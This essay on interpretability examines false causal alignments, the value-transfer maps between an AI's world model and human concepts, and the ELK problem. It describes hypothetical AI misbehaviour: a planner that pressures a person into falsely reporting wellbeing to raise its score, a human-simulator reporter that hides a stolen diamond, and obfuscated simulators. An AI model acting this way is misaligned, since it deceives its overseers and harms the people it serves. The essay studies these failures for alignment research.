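The hypothesis predicts the result of every swap between a man and a woman, although the model never uses the gender neuron. The hypothesis fails in the last row because the model outputs "the woman is" even without a swap. A false hypothesis is harder to detect if it also correctly predicts the model's output without an intervention.

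Invertible linear maps make false alignments easier to construct than rotations do. When we swap one coordinate of a linear map, the result is

new state = base + (r · (source − base)) w.

The swap measures the difference between the inputs along r and adds that difference along w. With a rotation, r and w must be the same, but an invertible linear map only requires r · w = 1. In the example, we can measure gender alone, with r = (1, 0), and change both coordinates, with w = (1, λ). This is the same as using gender and number − λ × gender as the new coordinates. If gender changes and the second new coordinate stays fixed, number changes by λ times the change in gender.

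The theorem for linear maps gives the conditions under which a suitable amount of amplification exists. Let a be the movement along the steering direction per unit of difference along the discriminative direction. Let M be the size of the largest steering reading on any input, G the smallest gap between a steering reading and a threshold, and S the largest difference in discriminative readings within a class.

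1. Inputs from different classes differ by more than 2δ_d, so a swap between them always crosses the threshold if a is at least (M + δ_s)/(2δ_d).
2. Inputs from the same class differ by at most S, so a swap between them never crosses it by accident if a is below G/S.

A suitable map therefore exists if the two directions aren't parallel and

G/S > (M + δ_s)/(2δ_d).

Rotations can't amplify the difference, so the theorem for rotations has stricter conditions. The classes must be far enough apart that δ_d > M + δ_s, and S + S′ must be less than 2G, where S′ is the largest difference in steering readings within a class. In the example, the gender readings differ by 2, and a swap along one rotated direction can change the number reading by at most 1. If singular subjects had a number reading of −1.5, no such swap would produce a plural verb, but a linear map with λ = 1 would raise the reading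 by 2, to 0.5.

Both proofs also need the network to agree with the hypothesis when there is no swap, a condition that the theorems don't list. For two inputs of the same class, the proofs show only that the output stays the same. The last row of the table shows that this isn't enough.

### Gender and verbs, and the carried 1

Sutter and colleagues used maps slightly more flexible than rotations to look for parasite features. These maps rotate the whole layer and then apply an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. The researchers swap one of these two coordinates.

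The first experiment tested the gender hypothesis on Pythia-1B, with 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 for testing. The flexible maps gave the subject's gender strong control over whether the model preferred singular or plural verbs, and rotations gave it less control. The researchers trained the maps to leave the verb unchanged for pairs of the same gender, so they didn't count the failure in the last row of the table.

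In Qwen2-1.5B, the flexible maps also did better than rotations. In the best layer, they multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12. Ordinary rotations can therefore produce a strong effect for a hypothesis that nobody believes.

The second experiment is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. The *MIB* benchmark proposes that a model adds two-digit numbers by computing the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits and a carried 1. If we copy the carry variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the flexible maps appeared to find it, with the best results in layer 20.

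Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the carried 1 raise or lower the answer by n instead of 10, and the maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every n from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition uses a carried 1 to change the answer by 3. Success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the carried 1 in the normal way, or that it stores the carried 1 in a form that rotations can't isolate.

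They got a similar result with sentences like "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by a question about the sentiment. Copying the topic from a sentence about food raised the odds of the answer "negative" over "positive", even though both sentences were positive. Across topics, swaps multiplied the odds of the intended answer by 37 on average. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that weren't in the training data, so testing on new words didn't expose the false alignment. Li and colleagues' method, which looks for inputs where swaps fail, wouldn't help much with the carried 1 either, because nearly all the swaps succeed.

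### What removal tests and landscapes can show

To check whether Llama needs the two coordinates found for the carried 1, Sutter and colleagues removed them from layer 20. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. If all ones digits are equally likely, 45% of additions involve a carry, so a model that lost track of the carry should make far more mistakes.

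This is good but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't depend on these coordinates for the carry. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts can compensate, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, and the model might have a second copy of the carry. It might also have finished using the carry by layer 20, since Feucht and colleagues traced most of the model's addition to layer 18.

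A large drop in accuracy wouldn't show that an alignment is faithful either. In the example with the gender neuron, removing both coordinates would ruin verb agreement because the model needs number, even though it doesn't use gender. Sutter and colleagues couldn't use a removal test for the gender hypothesis in Pythia because the model doesn't perform that task.

Their other test is an intervention landscape. They choose points throughout the plane of the two coordinates, move a random test prompt to each point and record how the output changes. They then compare this map of outputs with where the prompts naturally lie.

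For comparison, they made a landscape for ordinary subject-verb agreement. Singular and plural subjects each lie in the region that produces the matching verb form. In the landscapes for gender and for the carried 1, however, the two classes of prompts differ along one diagonal, but the output changes along the other. All the prompts start in a region where the intervention leaves the output unchanged, so the difference between the classes does not control the output.

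Landscapes are easy to read in two dimensions, but nobody can draw one for a block of 256 coordinates. They also can't show that a variable such as the carried 1 is absent from the network, because the model could store it elsewhere or nonlinearly.

There is also no formal definition of when two directions are unrelated. Sutter and colleagues suggest two signs. Either the concepts have nothing to do with each other in the training data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the output changes. Gender and verb number show the first sign, but a carried 1 and an increase of 10 are related, so that case relies on the second.

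Plotting additions with and without a carry separately would strengthen the test. A real carry variable has only two settings, so an answer that already includes the carry could not gain another 10.

### Would clusters of neurons have avoided these failures?

Swapping whole neurons avoids the illusion in the three-unit network because the dormant unit is 0 on every input. It also avoids the parasite feature when gender and number each have their own neuron, because number is −0.5 for both the man and the woman and stays −0.5 after any swap.

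Both examples put the relevant quantities on separate neurons, though. Suppose the two neurons instead contain

N₁ = (gender + number)/√2, N₂ = (gender − number)/√2.

Copying N₁ from the woman to the man is now the same as the 45-degree swap, and it produces a plural verb. The false alignment uses a single neuron, and we would need a rotation to see that gender and number are separate. Neuron-aligned clusters therefore protect against parasite features only if the neurons match the concepts the network uses.

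Grant and colleagues give an example with four neurons, in which the network's answer depends on the sign of

h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄.

On natural inputs, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel out and only h₃ and h₄ affect the output. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) outputs 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) outputs −1. Copying only h₂ from the source into the base produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which also outputs −1. A researcher would therefore attribute to h₂ a decision that the network makes using h₃ and h₄. Putting h₁ and h₂ in the same cluster prevents this error, since copying both leaves the output at 1. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

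In the GPT-2 case, swapping all the neurons in the MLP block avoided the false result, but a search for the best subset of neurons might have separated signals that normally cancel each other. For the carried 1, the benchmark's search over neurons also did badly, so it would have avoided the false alignment only because it found no convincing alignment.

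## What can be certified about values when concepts overlap?

False alignments can occur with rotations and even with single neurons, so we can't trust a map just because it belongs to a certain class. How much this matters for values depends on what we want the map for. Someone who uses a map τ from an AI's model to a person's concepts may rely on any of three claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Use in value transfer |
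|---|---|---|
| Reading | τ gives the right value of a concept in a given state | Scoring outcomes that the AI's model has predicted |
| Prediction | The person's model correctly predicts how an intervention changes the concept | Checking a plan by reasoning in human terms |
| Separate control | Somebody can change one concept while the others stay fixed | Editing one concept, or finding out how much people care about it |

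A concept's value can be read without variable clusters, because the value-transfer formula uses τ only as a function of the complete state. Two concepts can therefore share any number of variables. Reading a value doesn't require an exact transformation either. For example, total cholesterol is easy to read from LDL and HDL, although it has no single effect on heart disease.

An exact transformation also doesn't guarantee a correct reading, as the example of the map to the neighbor's flat showed. Zaghw and colleagues don't assume that the concepts in the high-level model match the real factors that generated the network's inputs. Their theorem can therefore show that a concept keeps its causal role when the coordinates change, but not that it was the right concept.

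Prediction requires an exact transformation that covers the interventions in question, but it also doesn't require separate clusters. Zaghw and colleagues make this point with their XOR example, where the two models still give matching results for every transported intervention even though the concepts no longer have separate clusters.

Overlap threatens the claim that we can control concepts separately. Separate clusters of neurons are enough to guarantee separate control, and so are separate clusters in new coordinates if we can intervene in those coordinates. We need neuron clusters only if we have to intervene by fixing whole neurons, and even then the displays with changeable wiring are an exception. These requirements for reading and separate control are inferences from the definitions, not published theorems about values.

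Evidence for any of the three claims must come from a search that restricts the alignment map φ, because an unrestricted search can make almost any algorithm fit. The restriction is not a condition for the map to be correct, since a correct map remains correct however complicated φ is.

An AI that plans with its own model mostly needs reading, but τ then has to be right in every state the planner considers.

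### The case for distributed maps

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on AI alignment, describes the world as a causal graph in which an AI at first sees only the nearest nodes, its sensory inputs. A world model reconstructs the distant nodes so the AI can respond to changes in them.

If what people value is among those distant nodes, it shouldn't matter whether the AI stores such a node in one neuron or across a thousand. The rotated equality network has the same information and outputs as the original. If its two concepts were things people cared about, each outcome would get the same score from both networks. Yet a rule that requires a separate cluster of neurons for each concept would accept the original and reject the rotated version.

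Some sound translations overlap even more. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a person who thinks of a diamond as being in a vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The AI's model instead has a variable for each point in space that records what is there. To find the diamond, the translation has to check the variables for all the points.

If the person also cares where the robber is, the map has to go through the same points again. The two concepts then share every variable, but the map gets both locations right. Coordinates that recorded each object's position would separate the concepts, but they aren't a rotation of the original ones, so a rule that allows only rotations would reject this translation too. Christiano and colleagues expect each human variable to be a function of some subset of the AI's variables, but don't require the subsets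 to be separate.

One reason for having clusters, according to Sutter and colleagues, is that a map without them can be so entangled that it provides little insight into the network. That is a serious drawback for explaining how the network works, but it matters less for scoring outcomes, where the map only has to give the right answer.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is more optimistic. It argues that an advanced AI's world model would probably store concepts in a consistent format, because many parts of the AI would need to use it. If so, somebody who worked out the format could read all the concepts at once, wherever they were.

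Current language models provide mixed evidence for this. The essay cites a technique, ROME, that can edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model describes the tower as being in Rome, but it doesn't mention the tower when it talks about Rome. A map could therefore include one place where a model stores a fact and miss others that the model uses in different contexts.

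### The cost of each added freedom

Suppose we want to find a single concept in a layer of 768 neurons. If the concept has to be one neuron, there are 768 candidates. With a rotation, it can be any direction, which takes 767 numbers to specify. With an invertible linear map, it can have two different directions, one for measuring the concept and one for moving the state, which together take 1,534 numbers. With arbitrary invertible maps, there is no limit on how many numbers it can take to specify the concept.

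Each of these classes contains the ones before it, so allowing more maps can raise the best score but cannot lower it, whether the added maps are sound or false.

Parasite features are one way the linear classes can fail. In the example with gender and verbs, the map can read gender correctly and still misrepresent its effects. A parasite feature therefore threatens prediction more than reading. A map could correctly identify which people are well but attribute effects to their wellbeing that something else causes. Changing tools may not help, since Sutter and colleagues suspect that linear probes and sparse autoencoders could also combine unrelated directions.

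A certificate for a map should specify the class of maps, the interventions and the tests. Suppose a search over rotations found a map for which all 1,000 randomly chosen swaps between short sentences gave the predicted output. If those swaps were not used to train the map, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of swaps of that kind. This figure doesn't apply to longer sentences, larger changes in the network's state or states that a planner has searched for.

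Tests can also unintentionally omit important cases. In the parasite feature experiments, the researchers trained their maps only on inputs that the model handled correctly. That is reasonable when studying how a model succeeds, but someone transferring values would also want to know what the map does when the AI is mistaken.

Even perfect swaps are indirect evidence about reading the network's internal states. Sutter and colleagues point out that distributed alignment search mostly ignores how τ translates those states, and value transfer depends on that translation.

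### Wellbeing and reported wellbeing

Suppose an AI's model has one variable for a person's wellbeing and another for the person's own report of it. We want the map τ to read wellbeing, but the one we have found reads the report. We test it on 1,000 people whose wellbeing we know.

| Wellbeing | Report | People | The map's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 900 | Right |
| Bad | Bad | 90 | Right |
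| Bad | Good | 10 | Wrong |

The map scores 99%, but it is wrong in all ten cases where the two variables differ. Only those ten cases can show which variable the map uses, because the variables have the same value in the other 990. A smaller test could miss the problem. If such cases make up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them.

The errors become much more common once an AI uses the map to choose actions. Suppose good wellbeing is worth 10 points, and the AI is deciding what to do about someone who is ill and says so.

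| Action | Wellbeing afterwards | Report afterwards | Cost | Correct score | Score from the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat the illness | Good | Good | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pressure the person to say they are well | Bad | Good | 1 | −1 | 9 |

The AI chooses pressure every time it faces this decision, but only 1% of the test cases involved a false report. A 99% score on ordinary cases therefore doesn't mean that 99% of the AI's choices will be good.

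Requiring separate neuron clusters wouldn't help, because the faulty map has a separate cluster if the report has its own neuron. More data wouldn't help either if we got the labels by asking people how they were, because the faulty map would then score 100% and a map that read wellbeing correctly would score 99%.

In the person's model, treatment improves wellbeing, which improves the report, while pressure changes only the report. Testing with pressure exposes the faulty map, because its "wellbeing" variable rises when in the person's model it should stay the same. But the map passes if the tests include only treatments that work, since both variables then rise together. An exact transformation is therefore informative about values only if its interventions separate the valued concept from the things that usually accompany it.

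### When raising one concept also moves another

Separate control matters when a value function has more than one term. Suppose someone values wellbeing (W) and the freedom to make their own choices (F), each measured from 0 to 10, and their value function is U = W + 2F. Both are currently 5, so U is 15.

A researcher edits the AI's model to raise wellbeing to 6 and expects U to rise to 16. But wellbeing and freedom lie along overlapping directions, so the edit also lowers freedom to 4.4. U is actually 6 + 8.8 = 14.8, which is lower than before the edit.

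More generally, let U = aW + bF, and suppose that raising W by δ also changes F by cδ. The change in U is

(a + bc)δ.

Here a = 1, b = 2 and c = −0.6, so the net effect is −0.2 for each point of wellbeing. The edit does harm whenever c is below −a/b, which is −0.5 in this case. A side effect smaller than the intended effect can therefore make the edit harmful overall if the person cares more about the other concept.

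This leads to a bad decision if we calculate the score by assuming that freedom stayed at 5. If τ gives the correct values for both concepts after the edit, the value-transfer formula gives 14.8 and a planner will reject the change. We can therefore still score complete outcomes when concepts overlap, but it is unsafe to add up the effects of changing one concept at a time.

Overlap can also distort the value function itself. Suppose we don't know the weights and try to learn them by showing the person two outcomes that are meant to differ only in wellbeing. The outcomes are actually (5, 5) and (6, 4.4), and the person prefers the first by 0.2 points. If we assume only wellbeing changed, we will conclude its weight is −0.2. An AI that used this weight would try to reduce people's wellbeing, even if it read every concept perfectly.

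A change in a second concept is an error only if it comes from how we made the edit. If, in the person's own model, a certain way of improving wellbeing restricts freedom, then the fall in freedom is a real consequence, and the score should include it.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues' main example poses a problem like the one with reported wellbeing. An AI guards a diamond in a vault by choosing among sequences of actions. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each sequence, and an added component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train the reporter on situations simple enough that people can be sure of the answer.

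Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They compare two reporters. The direct translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's, as τ is supposed to do. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person would believe after seeing them.

If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there. But the two give the same answers on the training data when its labels are correct, so the data provide no reason to prefer the translator. If the labelers make a mistake, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. The same thing happened when we labeled wellbeing by asking people how they were.

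The Alignment Research Center published the work and announced it in *ARC's first technical report*, which described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A human simulator is also such a map, since it is a function from the AI's states to values of human concepts. Using it in the value-transfer formula would reward the AI for deceiving the camera.

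*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that correct feedback doesn't remove the ambiguity. In one example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly.

The theorem concerns training strategies that depend only on behavior and don't distinguish between agents that would all perform optimally under any change in the environment. No such strategy is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct. Training may instead produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. In Friedl and colleagues' setup, each question names a variable in the model of the environment, so the problem arises even if people and the AI use the same concepts.

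The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't cover methods that examine an AI's internal variables, as causal abstraction does. Christiano and colleagues think it seems necessary to use information beyond behavior.

Requiring separate clusters would give some protection against the human simulator, although Christiano and colleagues don't discuss this requirement. The simulator computes every concept from the same actions and video, so its concepts will usually share variables, which breaks the rule. But a predictor that models people may have a separate variable for each thing they would believe. A map that reads those variables can satisfy the rule and still give the simulator's wrong answers.

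Interventions help only when the person's model can represent them. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the vault's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that people don't know. The person's model has no intervention that corresponds to this attack, so the consistency condition doesn't cover it. A human simulator would also fail to report this kind of attack.

### Why penalising complexity may favor the wrong map

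If two reporters fit the data equally well, we could choose the simpler one. Christiano and colleagues explain that this might favor the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain the person's entire model and a method for drawing conclusions from it, while the translator only has to define the person's concepts in terms of the AI's. We could increase this difference in complexity by training a reporter to answer just one type of question.

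Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on the human model, so it stays the same as the AI improves. The translator may have to connect human concepts to rigid bodies, then to molecules, atoms and fields, and each layer can make it longer. For illustration, suppose the simulator takes 1,000 lines of code and the translator takes 50 lines per layer. The translator is simpler than the simulator with 4 layers (200 lines) but not with 30 (1,500 lines).

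Christiano and colleagues don't consider the physics example very realistic, and they note that it can't grow forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think translation could already be quite complex for existing neural networks. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth estimates a roughly 10–20% chance that AIs have concepts so alien that faithful translations fail or become very long. A complexity penalty would be most likely to select the simulator in that case.

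Restricting alignment maps to rotations also penalises complexity, so the same argument should apply to them. If an AI stores what people will say along a single direction but represents their actual wellbeing in a complicated way, a search over rotations will find what people will say and miss their wellbeing.

Christiano and colleagues consider several other penalties:

- **Computation time:** The translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, whereas the simulator has to work out what a person would think. They find this more hopeful, but it fails if simulating the person is easy on the training data and the predictor is very large.
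- **Working with many predictors:** The translator depends on exactly what each of the predictor's variables means, so it would give nonsense answers if those meanings changed. The simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with many predictors, and we could penalise it for that. But a simulator could pass by checking for the intended predictor and answering nonsensically if it finds any other.
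- **Inconsistent answers:** A simulator might report tampering in one situation and deny it in a nearly identical one where a person wouldn't notice. But a bad reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent.

The penalty for working with many predictors implies that a distributed map's stability across networks is weak evidence that it captures the right concept. A correct translation has to change whenever the AI's internal coordinates do, and a map that keeps working without adjustment may depend only on the AI's predicted observations.

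The center later held a competition for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe a problem with recognising a simulator by how well it helps with other tasks that involve predicting people. A simulator could be obfuscated, with its workings so disguised that it helps little with those tasks. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, even an obfuscated simulator could be simpler and faster than an honest translator.

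### Minimal and useful abstractions

Jenner's *Research agenda* proposes a theory of abstraction for computations in general, including neural networks. A computation has a set of memory states and a function f that carries out one step. An abstraction is a function A that discards some of the information in each state. It is consistent if there is an abstract step f′ such that, for every state m,

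A(f(m)) = f′(A(m)).

This resembles the condition for an exact transformation, with computational steps in place of interventions, and it doesn't require clusters.

Two useless abstractions always pass. One keeps the whole state, so A changes nothing. The other sends every state to the same value, which leaves nothing to predict. Jenner therefore also requires an abstraction to be as small as possible and to help predict the aspects of the output we care about. He acknowledges that much of the difficulty is in making these requirements precise, and that capturing the structure of a computation may require further criteria.

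These requirements rule out both useless abstractions, but they don't by themselves distinguish wellbeing from reported wellbeing. If we want to predict what people say, the smallest suitable abstraction may leave out wellbeing. To keep wellbeing, we would have to specify it as something we care about, which requires knowing how to recognise it in the AI's model.

Jenner also expects most practical abstractions to be only approximately consistent, and suggests measuring their consistency over a distribution of inputs or states. If that distribution resembled our 1,000 people, an average would give little weight to the ten false reports.

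Mechanistic anomaly detection, one application Jenner mentions, could help with those ten people. It checks whether a computation uses the same mechanism on a new input as on earlier ones, without anyone having to understand the mechanism. In our example, pressure leads to a good report in a different way than recovery does, so a detector trained on honest reports might flag a report made under pressure even if nobody had labeled any reports as false. It might also flag a new treatment that works, so somebody would still have to find out whether the patient was well.
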